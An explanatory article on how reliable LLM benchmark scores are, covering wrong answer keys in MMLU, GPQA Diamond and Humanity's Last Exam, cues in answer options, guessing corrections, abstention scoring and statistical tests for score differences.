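Software can show experts which questions to check first, but it can't yet replace them. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tests a method that looks for suspicious patterns in the probabilities a model gives to each option. The test used 373 MMLU questions that the MMLU-Redux experts had already checked, nine of which were faulty. One version of the method flagged two questions, both of them faulty. A broader version flagged 11 and caught four of the nine.

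### GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond should have fewer wrong answers, because for every question at least one outside specialist reached the official answer. Researchers and experts reworked 191 of its 198 questions for *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of correct and deliberately flawed solutions. The paper reports, however, that one of GPQA's original validators had expressed doubt about the answers to several questions.

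Model scores give a rough upper limit on the number of wrong official answers. GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest score Artificial Analysis lists, missed only about seven questions. A model that always reasoned correctly would miss nearly every question with a wrong official answer, so there should be no more than about seven. The limit isn't strict, because a model can match a wrong answer by making the same mistake as the question's writer or by having seen the answer key in training. But if 20 official answers were wrong, Astra would have had to match at least 13 of them in one of these ways.

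### FutureHouse's audit of HLE and the organisers' reply

HLE's reviewers did not have to check each solution in full. In July 2025, FutureHouse published an audit of the biology and chemistry questions, in which people and AI tools compared the official answers with published research. About 29% of those answers were incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up about 450 of HLE's 2,500 questions. If the rate holds for all of them, about 130 answers are flawed, or 5% of the whole benchmark, before counting any in other subjects.

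HLE's organisers responded in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Their 15.4% disagreement rate came from two rounds of student audits before the release, each covering 200 questions. After the first round, the organisers removed or revised problematic types of question, such as open-ended ones and those whose answers depended on rounding. If the 15.4% comes from the 200 questions in the second round, its margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

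"Humanity's Last Exam" also cites a review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the area FutureHouse had criticised. With several reviewers per question, the disagreement rate was about 18%. It rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, when a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. A physics audit found wrong answer keys for 16 of 99 HLE questions, a similar rate of about 16%.

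### Why disagreement is not the same as error

An expert can disagree with a correct answer. Suppose 10% of the official answers are wrong, and a reviewer spots all of them but also wrongly disputes 10% of the correct ones. The reviewer will dispute 19% of the answers, almost twice the true error rate. Counting an answer as wrong only when two reviewers independently dispute it would remove most of the false alarms. In practice, it would also miss some real errors that only one reviewer noticed.

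HLE's organisers give examples of such false alarms. In several cases, all but one reviewer missed a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the official answer. The organisers also mention answers based on contributors' own experiments, and some outside reviewers who treated questions asking only for the most plausible option as open questions.

These points are fair, but they don't remove the problem. The 18% remained after several reviewers had looked at the questions. In the organisers' own audits, the question's author joined the discussion and had an interest in defending the answer. Disagreement can also understate error, because a reviewer who shares the author's misconception won't object.

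Sometimes an official answer and its later correction are both defensible. One HLE question is about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a smaller model draft text that the larger one accepts or rejects. The question asks how often the drafts are accepted if the same model does both jobs. The official answer was originally less than 100% of the time, because the hardware rounds numbers slightly differently in the two steps. A later revision changed it to exactly 100%, which follows from the theory.

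### HLE-Verified

That revision comes from *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed all 2,500 questions in two stages. In the first, outside specialists separately judged each question, its official answer and its written solution. Several models also made eight attempts at each question, and in-house experts then decided whether to accept it. In the second, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs for questions that seemed fixable. Models suggested further repairs and checked the results, and the in-house experts made the final choice.

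| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed without changes | 668 | 27% |
| Revised, then confirmed | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

This does not mean that 46% of HLE's official answers are wrong. Some revisions only corrected the written solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, and others fixed formatting. The uncertain group may also include sound questions that the reviewers lacked the knowledge to confirm, such as questions about the humanities, because the repair stage covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science.

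Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revision, running each question five times. A lower calibration error is better.

| Model | Original HLE | HLE-Verified | Gain in points | Calibration error, original | Calibration error, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 7.8 | 56% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 7.9 | 40% | 32% |
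| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 10.0 | 45% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 8.8 | 55% | 46% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 8.2 | 66% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 11.5 | 56% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 9.1 | 73% | 63% |

The seven models ranked in the same order after the revision, except that Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking were no longer tied. But the gaps between them changed, with Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 falling from 7.1 points to 4.9.

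The models' ranking also changed on the questions whose wording or official answer was revised, with GPT-5.2 rising from third on the original versions to first on the revised ones. The models scored between 8% and 20% on these questions before the revision and between 43% and 52% after it. Comparing these gains with those on the full set suggests that the revised questions made up about a quarter of the test.

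Calibration improved because the test had been counting models as badly overconfident when they gave the right answer with 95% confidence but the answer key was wrong. The answer key therefore caused part of the high calibration errors at HLE's launch, along with the models and the filter.

Zhai and colleagues used models in the repairs, which could have biased the new answers towards what models tend to say. In one step, they instructed a model to review earlier model responses before proposing a correction. If any of the new answers copy a mistake that models share, the gains in the table are too large. However, the researchers treated the models' output as supporting evidence and left the final decisions to experts. They also work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, but the results show no obvious favour to Qwen, whose gain of 8.2 points was below the average of 9.0.

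### How filtering concentrates errors

HLE may have a larger share of wrong official answers than MMLU partly because of its adversarial filtering, which keeps only questions that models fail. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 submitted questions, 40 (4%) have a wrong official answer. If models fail all 40 of these and 15% of the other 960, the filter keeps 184 questions, of which about 22% have a wrong official answer. These numbers are not measurements of HLE.

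All 40 faulty questions pass the filter, along with 144 sound ones. The faulty questions now make up 40 of 184, or about 22%, before any expert has reviewed them. The filter added no errors, but it removed 816 sound questions and no faulty ones. In general, if e is the share of wrong answers among the submissions and f is the share of sound questions that the models fail:

share of wrong answers after filtering = e ÷ (e + (1 − e) × f)

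In the example, 18% of submissions get through, which is similar to HLE's rate of 13,000 questions from 70,000 attempts. If reviewers then caught half of the wrong answers and removed no sound questions, 20 of the remaining 164 questions (12%) would be faulty.

The problem gets worse as models improve. If the models failed only 5% of the sound questions, 48 of these would pass the filter along with the 40 faulty ones, and almost half of the filtered set would have wrong official answers. Anyone who builds a new benchmark by filtering against today's models therefore needs to check the answers much more carefully than HLE's organisers did in 2024.

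### The noise ceiling

A perfect model loses marks only on faulty items, so we can estimate the ceiling from how many of these there are and how often they cost it a mark:

ceiling = 100% − (share of faulty items × chance that a perfect model fails a faulty item)

A perfect model would score about 93.5% on MMLU if it failed all the faulty questions, and about 96.8% if it failed half of them. Most HLE items require an exact match, so a model will rarely match a wrong official answer by luck. Treating the 15.4% disagreement rate as the error rate gives HLE a ceiling of about 84.6%.

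| Benchmark | Basis for the estimate | Estimated noise ceiling | Best closed-book score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 6.49% of questions faulty | 93.5% to 97% | above 90% |
| GPQA Diamond | score of the best model | about 96% or higher | 96.3% |
| HLE | 15.4% expert disagreement | about 85% | 61.4% |

The HLE figure is the least certain of the three. HLE-Verified changed the wording or answer of about a quarter of the questions. If a perfect model would have failed all of these in their original form, the highest possible score would be about 75%. But some of the changes were minor, and models got up to a fifth of the original versions right, so these questions alone can't lower the limit that far. The questions that remain uncertain may contain further errors.

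Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.4% on the full HLE, about 39 points below a perfect score but only about 23 below a ceiling of 84.6%. If that ceiling is right, about 40% of the questions the model missed may have bad official answers, so a missed HLE question is fairly weak evidence of a gap in its knowledge.

Wrong official answers also shrink the measured differences between models. If two models get 70% and 60% of the sound questions right and both fail the remaining 15.4% of the test, they score 59.2% and 50.8% overall, so a ten-point difference appears as about 8.5 points.

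A score well above a reliable ceiling would be suspicious. If experts had firmly established that 15% of a test's exact-match answers were wrong and a model still scored 95%, the model must have reproduced many of the wrong answers, most likely because it had learned them from the answer key.

### Scores from launch to late 2026

The table shows how scores have risen on each benchmark. Most results come from sources discussed in earlier sections. GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond comes from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026). The last MMLU row is based on a general statement by HLE's organisers that leading models exceed 90%.

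| Benchmark | Date | Model | Score | Type of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | GPT-3 | 43.9% | closed-book |
| MMLU | March 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% | closed-book |
| MMLU | 2024 | GPT-4o | 88.7% | closed-book |
| MMLU | January 2026 | leading models | above 90% | closed-book |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | GPT-4 | 38.8% | closed-book |
| GPQA Diamond | September 2024 | o1 | 77.3% | closed-book |
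| GPQA Diamond | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 92% | closed-book |
| GPQA Diamond | late 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | closed-book |
| HLE | January 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | closed-book |
| HLE | February 2025 | OpenAI's deep research agent | 26% | with tools |
| HLE | August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | closed-book |
| HLE | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | closed-book |
| HLE | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 64.7% | with tools |
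| HLE | late 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.4% | closed-book |

MMLU scores almost doubled between 2020 and early 2023, then rose by a few points over the next three years as they approached the ceiling. GPQA Diamond scores doubled in ten months. On HLE, the best closed-book score rose by more than 50 points in under two years, although some of the early rise came from how the questions were filtered.

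### When a benchmark is saturated

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest level the test seems to allow. If the top scores are close together but low, the researchers call the benchmark stagnated, because better models may later get scores that differ more.

They measured this for 60 text-based benchmarks, including MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and HLE. For each one, they took the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and compared it with the size of gap that random variation could produce:

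R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of that difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the random variation, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation.

That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. They treated each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions, so that the largest tests would not dominate. On GPQA Diamond, where the five scores they used ranged from 82.9% to 87.7%, the index is high (0.88) with the square root of 198 questions but low (0.16) with all 198. (The study lists 564 questions for Diamond, and the square root of that number would give 0.80.) When they used the full number of questions for every benchmark, only 18% of benchmarks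 stayed in the same band, though the order from most to least saturated barely changed. The order is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

Newer scores leave less doubt about GPQA Diamond. As of 1 September 2026, Vals AI ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 with 94.70%. The gap between first and third equals one and a half questions. For these three models, the index is 0.89 even with all 198 questions. Vals AI has therefore archived the benchmark.

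The leading models' scores on GPQA Diamond now differ by so few questions that its few doubtful official answers could decide their ranking. A model that scores two questions higher than another may have solved two more hard problems, or it may have matched two wrong official answers.

Akhtar and colleagues also looked for features that protect a benchmark from saturation. The most consistent effects were that older tests and tests with fewer questions were more saturated. Part of the size effect comes from the formula, because more questions mean a smaller standard error and so a lower index. Tests with private questions were no less saturated than public ones, but the sample included only eight private tests. Multiple-choice and free-form tests were also about equally saturated. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than others of the same age.

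Saturation can be good news, since it may mean that models have mastered what the test measures. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Epoch AI calls GPQA "clearly saturated" and argues that the usual design for reasoning tests no longer works. That design combines text-only questions, tasks that take a person a few hours at most, answers that are easy to grade, and problems that human experts can still solve better than AI. Epoch AI recommends dropping at least one of these conditions, for example by using unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check.

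### Revised versions of HLE

HLE is not saturated in the same way, but its answer key has led several groups to produce new versions.

| Version | Made by | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| HLE Bio/Chem Gold | FutureHouse | a smaller, checked set of biology and chemistry questions |
| HLE-Verified | researchers at Alibaba | all 2,500 questions, marked as confirmed, revised or uncertain |
| HLE-Rolling | HLE's organisers | a version of HLE with regular corrections and new questions |
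| HLE-Diamond | HLE's organisers | 1,000 questions without answer options, half on reasoning and half on knowledge |

In their *Nature* paper, HLE's organisers announced HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version for researchers to move to once the best models reach the original's noise ceiling. Updates can fix errors and add questions that models haven't seen, but scores are comparable only within the same edition.

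HLE-Diamond has replaced the full benchmark in Artificial Analysis' index. Removing faulty questions should raise every model's score, but the mix of questions also changed, so it's impossible to tell from a model's scores on the two versions how much of the difference comes from the cleaner answer key.

An HLE score means little unless the tester says which version it comes from, because so many are in use. In Zhai and colleagues' results, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than GPT-5.2 on both the original questions and HLE-Verified, but its 40.4% on the original questions is lower than GPT-5.2's 43.3% on HLE-Verified.

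## Does a right answer show that the model solved the problem?

Wrong official answers cost models marks that they deserve. Models also earn marks on questions they couldn't solve, most simply by guessing.

### Correcting for guesses

Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and picks at random from n options on every other question. Its expected score is:

score = k + (1 − k) ÷ n

Solving for k gives a formula that corrects a score for guessing. GPT-4's 39% on GPQA becomes (0.39 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25), or about 19%. By this estimate, GPT-4 could answer 19% of the questions and guessed on the other 81%, getting a quarter of those right.

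The formula is accurate only if a model guesses at random among all the options whenever it can't determine the answer. If GPT-4 could rule out one wrong option each time it guessed, a third of its guesses would be correct, and it would have answered only about 9% of the questions correctly without guessing. If plausible wrong options reduced its success rate on guesses to 10%, it would have answered about 32% correctly without guessing.

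The correction changes high scores less. It lowers GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% on GPQA Diamond to 95.1%. It also can't change the order of models that score above chance on the same test, because it applies the same formula to every score.

### How the options help

A model that can't solve a problem directly may be able to try each option until one fits. It can also eliminate options that are clearly wrong, or estimate the answer and choose the nearest option.

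Chandak and colleagues describe an MMLU-Pro question that asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas doubles its volume in a reversible expansion. The official answer is 0, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Google's Gemma 3 27B calculated only the gas's entropy change, 2.88 J/K, and chose the closest option, 3.2 J/K. If 3.2 had been the official answer, the model would have earned a mark even though the value it calculated was 10% too low.

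In the same question, the correct answer, 0, is the only one of the ten options without a unit. In a biology question, the correct option lists six parts of a cell and every other option lists three. A model could answer either question correctly by picking the odd one out.

In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without answer options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could see the options while reasoning. Guessing explains only part of this gap. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.3% without options, and random guesses on the questions it missed would have raised that to about 83%. With options, nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90%. Some of the gap may come from strict marking, because a program graded the free-form answers and rejected numbers that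 were wrong in their last stated digit.

The researchers also replaced one option in each question with "No other option is correct". In some questions they replaced the correct option, and in the rest they replaced a wrong one. Most models' scores fell by 2 to 15 points. When the correct option was missing, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 chose the new option only 58% of the time and a wrong option the rest of the time.

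### Hiding the question

If the options contain clues, a model should beat chance without seeing the question. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) describes an early experiment that tested this by showing models only the four options and having them name a letter. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger repeated it with 12 newer models in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), using MMLU and two other science and knowledge tests. All 12 models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a test of school science.

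The researchers then read the models' written reasoning. Some of it relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out what the missing question was. When they guessed at the question and answered correctly, the guessed question matched the original in meaning 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with only 9% and 13% when they answered incorrectly.

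Balepur and colleagues argue that beating chance without seeing the question isn't always a flaw, since inferring the question from the answer options takes knowledge. That is reasonable, but the score may still overstate how well a model answers users, who don't give it a list of options. The researchers also couldn't rule out that the models remembered some of the questions.

Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. On questions it had not trained on, it scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro. Corrected for guessing, those scores are about 19% and 34%, so MMLU-Pro's ten options seem to contain more clues to the answer than MMLU's four. The options that GPT-4 Turbo wrote for MMLU-Pro may differ in style from the correct answers, and stray spaces in some correct options may also have helped the model.

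These figures show how many clues a model could learn to use, but ordinary models use fewer. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% when given MMLU-Pro's options alone. Raman and colleagues, who also didn't train their models on the options, found that most got less help from MMLU-Pro's options than from MMLU's. The difference between specially trained and ordinary models would matter most if a developer trained a model heavily on questions in the benchmark's style.

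### Removing the options

Testers can avoid these clues by removing the options and having a judge compare the model's response with the official answer, as HLE does. Chandak and colleagues call this answer matching.

To test answer matching, the researchers marked about 1,600 replies by hand, half on GPQA Diamond and half on MMLU-Pro. They kept only questions that made sense without the answer options and had a single correct answer, which left 126 of Diamond's 198 questions and 493 of the 800 from MMLU-Pro. On these, answer matching agreed with the human marks much more closely than multiple-choice marking did.

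The same was true of their mathematics problems, which also exist in a multiple-choice version. Judges given the official answer scored 0.97 and 0.98 for agreement with the checking program, but multiple-choice marks scored only 0.26. In 85% of the disagreements, the model had picked the right option but couldn't produce the right answer without seeing the options.

Models scored more than 20% lower on the 126 GPQA Diamond questions when they weren't given answer options, and the best model reached 60% without them. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

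The results on answer matching mostly concern science and mathematics, because dropping the unsuitable questions removed many in law, psychology and history. A model might also get credit for a vague answer or for giving several answers at once, but Chandak and colleagues didn't test this.

### Moving and rewording the options

A model that has solved a problem should choose the same answer wherever it appears in the list. Megagon's *Order Matters*, an early study, reported that reordering the options changed performance by up to 75%. In 2026, Nowak and colleagues found that models did better on MMLU-Pro when the options were in their original order, which suggests that order still affects scores. Models may do better with that order because they saw it in training.

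The order of the answer options seems to affect models' rankings less than it affects their individual answers. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compares 31 models on ARC. Shuffling the options, or labelling them with numbers instead of letters, changed the ranking less than several changes to the scoring rules did.

Testers can measure the effect or design tests to limit it. One method, CircularEval, repeats each question with the options rotated and gives credit only if the model chooses correctly every time. With four options, a model that guesses at random each time has a 1 in 256 chance of success.

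Artificial Analysis's AA-Symmetry test moves or rewords the options or negates the question. A model scores 0 if its preferred answer changes; otherwise, its score depends on how steady its chance-corrected confidence is. For example, a model might give its preferred answer a probability of 90% in one version of a four-option question and 70% in another. The corrected values are 87% and 60%, a difference of 27 points, so the model scores 0.73 out of 1.

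### Letting a model decline

Ordinary marking encourages guessing, because a blank earns nothing and a guess might earn a mark. Some school exams discourage it by deducting 1/(n − 1) of a mark for each wrong answer on a question with n options, which makes a random guess worth zero on average. If a model answers every question, this gives the same result as the correction above. GPT-4's 39% on GPQA would be 0.39 − 0.61 ÷ 3, or 19% again. The deduction measures something new only when a model leaves some questions blank.

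When *Check The Scoreboard* applied this rule, the models ranked in nearly the same order as by accuracy. They seldom declined on ARC and MMLU but declined more often on a harder graduate-level test. GPT-5 models rarely declined, while Cohere's Command-R+ often did.

Artificial Analysis' HLE-MultiChoice takes HLE's text-only multiple-choice questions and adds an option to decline. Its main score also takes confidence into account:

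points = 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer, and c is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it's wrong.

| Probability on the chosen answer | Points if right | Points if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.5 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 87.5 | 37.5 |
| 20% | 68 | 48 |

Any probability the model assigns to "I don't know" lowers p and moves its score towards 50. A model that guesses at random among five options averages 52 points if it reports its true 20% chance of being right, and 27.5 if it reports 90%.

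How often a model declines to answer also depends on how the tester offers that choice. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) merged the options of several questions into one pool and asked models to match each question with its answer. They then deleted some of the correct answers and told the models that they could answer "none". On a reading test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still chose an answer for 70% of the questions whose correct answer had been deleted. When the same questions appeared separately with "none of these" as a printed option, it chose an answer for only 24% of them, but it also declined 16% of the answerable questions, up from 5%.

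*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes a useful follow-up. If a model chooses "Unknown", the testers remove that option, tell the model the question can be reasoned out, and ask again.

### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Most HLE questions have no options, but a model can still reach the right answer by a bad argument. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, checked how often this happens in physics. They chose questions for which a lucky guess was unlikely:

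| Selection step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| All HLE questions in physics and related fields | 228 |
| Text-only questions | 178 |
| Exact-match questions | 144 |
| Questions that need several steps of physical reasoning | 99 |
| After setting aside 9 for a trial of the marking | 90 |
| After dropping 11 with faults such as several defensible answers | 79 |

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered all 79 questions once, in numbered steps, producing 237 solutions. Physicists checked 174 of them, looking for the first false statement in each. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 checked all 237 and debated their findings. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. The researchers corrected the official answers to 14 questions so that a wrong answer key didn't count against a model.

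| Final answer | Reasoning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | No error found | 130 |
| Right | At least one error | 24 |
| Wrong | At least one error | 83 |

About 16% of the right answers (24 of 154) had an error in the solution, but most of these errors did little harm. In eight solutions, the model corrected the mistake or made it while exploring an approach it later dropped. Seven mistakes were in side remarks. Another seven were calculation errors that didn't affect the result, such as a wrong factor that appeared twice and cancelled out.

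Only two solutions, or 1.3% of the right answers, lacked a valid argument. One question asked whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model answered "down" because the vibrations get weaker, but the frequency goes down because the mute adds mass. The other question asked how many values in a set lie below 14. The model wrongly argued that two of them were identical. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so its count was right.

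This is good evidence that a right answer to a hard, multi-step HLE question usually rests on a sound written argument. But two cases are too few to give a precise rate, and the checking was difficult. The physicists and the AI checkers agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. The checkers also had the official answers, which may have made them more likely to miss subtle mistakes in solutions that reached the right answer. GPT-5.5 also helped check its own work. The study left out multiple-choice and factual-recall questions, where lucky answers should be more common. A model's written steps may also differ from the process that produced its answer.

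Marking the reasoning automatically would be harder than marking the answer. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to find the errors without the official answers. The models averaged 64% accuracy when flawed and sound solutions were weighted equally, compared with 50% for chance. The best, Claude Fable 5, reached 84%. Giving the models the official answers helped them catch many more errors in solutions with wrong final answers, but there was no sign that it helped with the 24 whose final answers were correct.

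### How well the case for multiple choice holds up

The low cost of marking multiple choice matters less than it used to. Chandak and colleagues tested 17 models and found that answer matching cost no more in total than multiple choice, even with a large model as the checker. The models wrote longer replies when they had options, often solving the problem first and then going through the list. Multiple choice still saves the work of finding questions that make sense without options.

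Adding options lowers the score a model can expect from random guessing, but the model can still rule options out. Eltahir and colleagues show this by pooling the options from several questions, so that the wrong options include plausible answers to the other questions in the pool. Each GPQA pool had 20 options for five questions, and each MMLU-Pro pool had 30 options for three. The models below answered without extended reasoning, so their scores are lower than usual.

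| Model | GPQA, separate | GPQA, pooled | MMLU-Pro, separate | MMLU-Pro, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.7% | 81.2% | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65.5% | 50.8% | 76.5% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.1% | 37.6% | 72.5% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.6% | 23.4% | 42.6% | 25.0% |

Eltahir and colleagues attribute the whole fall in scores to models losing the benefit of elimination, but some of it occurs because random guesses succeed less often. Pooling lowers the score expected from random guessing on GPQA from 25% to 5%. After correcting for this, Gemma 4 26B scores about 35% on separate questions and 34% on pooled ones. On MMLU-Pro, the corrected scores are 69% and 50%, so this model could still gain a lot by elimination with ten options per question. The correction is probably too small for the pooled questions, since a model can often tell which options belong to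 which question and guess among those.

Longer lists alone don't explain the fall. When the researchers filled the pools for the reading test with correct answers to unrelated questions, every text model did at least as well as it did on ordinary multiple choice.

Changing a benchmark's format affects models' rankings less than their scores. Across 11 models, the rank correlation between separate and pooled questions was 0.96 on MMLU-Pro and 0.94 on GPQA, where 1 means an identical order. But the models' ordinary GPQA scores ranged from 31% to 89%, and almost any reasonable test would rank models that far apart in roughly the same order. Models with closer scores can swap places. Qwen3-8B led Gemma 3 27B by 3.1 points on separate GPQA questions and trailed it by 3.6 on pooled ones. Chandak and colleagues also found statistically significant rank changes when they removed the answer options.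 Several small commercial chat models moved up, and some open models dropped.

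## When is a difference between two scores real?

Two models with similar scores can also change order by chance. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and a different 198 of the same kind would suit some models better and others worse. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore treats a test as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions. A model's score then estimates its average over the whole pool.

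### The uncertainty in one score

The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true average. For a test with n questions and a score of p, it is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If testers drew many tests from the same pool and calculated an interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true average. For a score of 95% on GPQA Diamond, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 198) = 0.0155, or about 1.5 points, so the interval extends about 3 points on either side of the score.

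| Benchmark | Questions | Score | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 60% | 3.5 points | ±6.8 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 95% | 1.5 points | ±3.0 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 65% | 1.5 points | ±3.0 points |
| HLE | 2,500 | 60% | 1.0 points | ±1.9 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 90% | 0.3 points | ±0.5 points |

One point on GPQA Diamond is two questions, compared with 25 on HLE. Halving an interval takes four times as many questions.

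The formula is unreliable for small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn that it usually makes error bars too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, if a model got all 19 of GPQA Diamond's biology questions right, the formula would give a standard error of zero, implying no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, would run from 83% to 100%. The problem is milder on the full set of 198 GPQA Diamond questions. For a model that got 191 right, the formula's interval and the Wilson interval would differ by about one percentage point at each end.

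The confidence interval also treats the questions as a random sample from a hypothetical larger pool. HLE's questions weren't chosen at random, because its makers kept ones that particular models had failed. The interval covers only the chance variation from sampling questions, so it leaves out the effects of wrong official answers and contamination.

### Comparing two models question by question

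When developers publish only total scores, a reader can estimate the standard error of the difference by squaring the two scores' standard errors, adding them and taking the square root. For two models near 95% on GPQA Diamond, this gives about 2.2 points. Their scores would have to differ by more than 4.3 points, or about nine questions, for a 95% confidence interval around the difference to exclude zero.

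This calculation treats the two models as if they had taken separate tests. In fact they answered the same questions, and if the test happens to contain many easy ones, both scores go up. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, so that this shared luck cancels out. Only the questions on which the models differ then matter. If the first model alone gets b questions right, the second alone gets c right, and the test has n questions:

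difference = (b − c) ÷ n

standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

This follows from assigning each question +1 if only the first model got it right, −1 if only the second did, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the difference between the models' scores. The variance is the average of their squares, (b + c) ÷ n, minus the square of the difference. Dividing the variance by n and taking the square root gives the standard error. Miller's version divides by n − 1 at one step, which makes almost no difference with hundreds of questions.

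Suppose two models score 60% and 58% on HLE, a gap of 50 questions. The table shows how much the result depends on whether they answer the same questions correctly.

| Overlap between the models | b | c | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 630 | 580 | 1.4 points | −0.7 to 4.7 points |
| Large | 225 | 175 | 0.8 points | 0.4 to 3.6 points |

With a large overlap, the two-point lead is statistically significant, meaning that luck alone would rarely produce it. That overlap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.67 between the models' marks. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) gives correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 for leading models on popular tests. At a correlation of 0.5, a two-point lead on HLE would be only just significant.

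Near the top of GPQA Diamond, models disagree on so few questions that simple counting is safer than the formula. Suppose one model gets four questions right that the other misses, and the other gets none right that the first misses. By the formula, this lead is just significant. But if the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and four tosses all land the same way one time in eight. The lead is therefore not significant under McNemar's test, which uses this kind of counting. Five tosses all land the same way one time in 16, and six do so one time in 32. At the usual 5% threshold, a lead of fewer than six questions, or three points, can therefore never be significant when each model answers each question once. In Artificial Analysis' results, GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 95.3%, a difference of two questions.

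A paired comparison requires each model's score on each question, but most developers publish only totals. Epoch AI publishes logs showing how it scored each answer in its own GPQA Diamond runs, and Stanford AIMS Lab has a public record of how several systems answered individual HLE questions.

### Comparing many models

If two models are equally good, a test at the 5% threshold will still find a significant difference between them one time in 20. A leaderboard involves many such comparisons, which makes at least one false difference more likely. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models, which form six pairs. At least one pair differed significantly in 19% of the simulations.

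The usual correction for comparing many pairs of models is to require stronger evidence for each difference as the number of pairs grows. Mandujano Reyes compared six small, older models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, where they scored between 23.8% and 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly at the ordinary threshold, but only three did after this correction. One of those three fell just short of significance under another reasonable method.

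Even a very large test can fail to show which of two closely ranked models is better. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed a 2024 table of nine models' MMLU scores, based on about 14,000 questions. After a correction for comparing all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o. Chandrahas had only the total scores. A paired comparison, which uses the models' results on each question, might have found some of these gaps significant.

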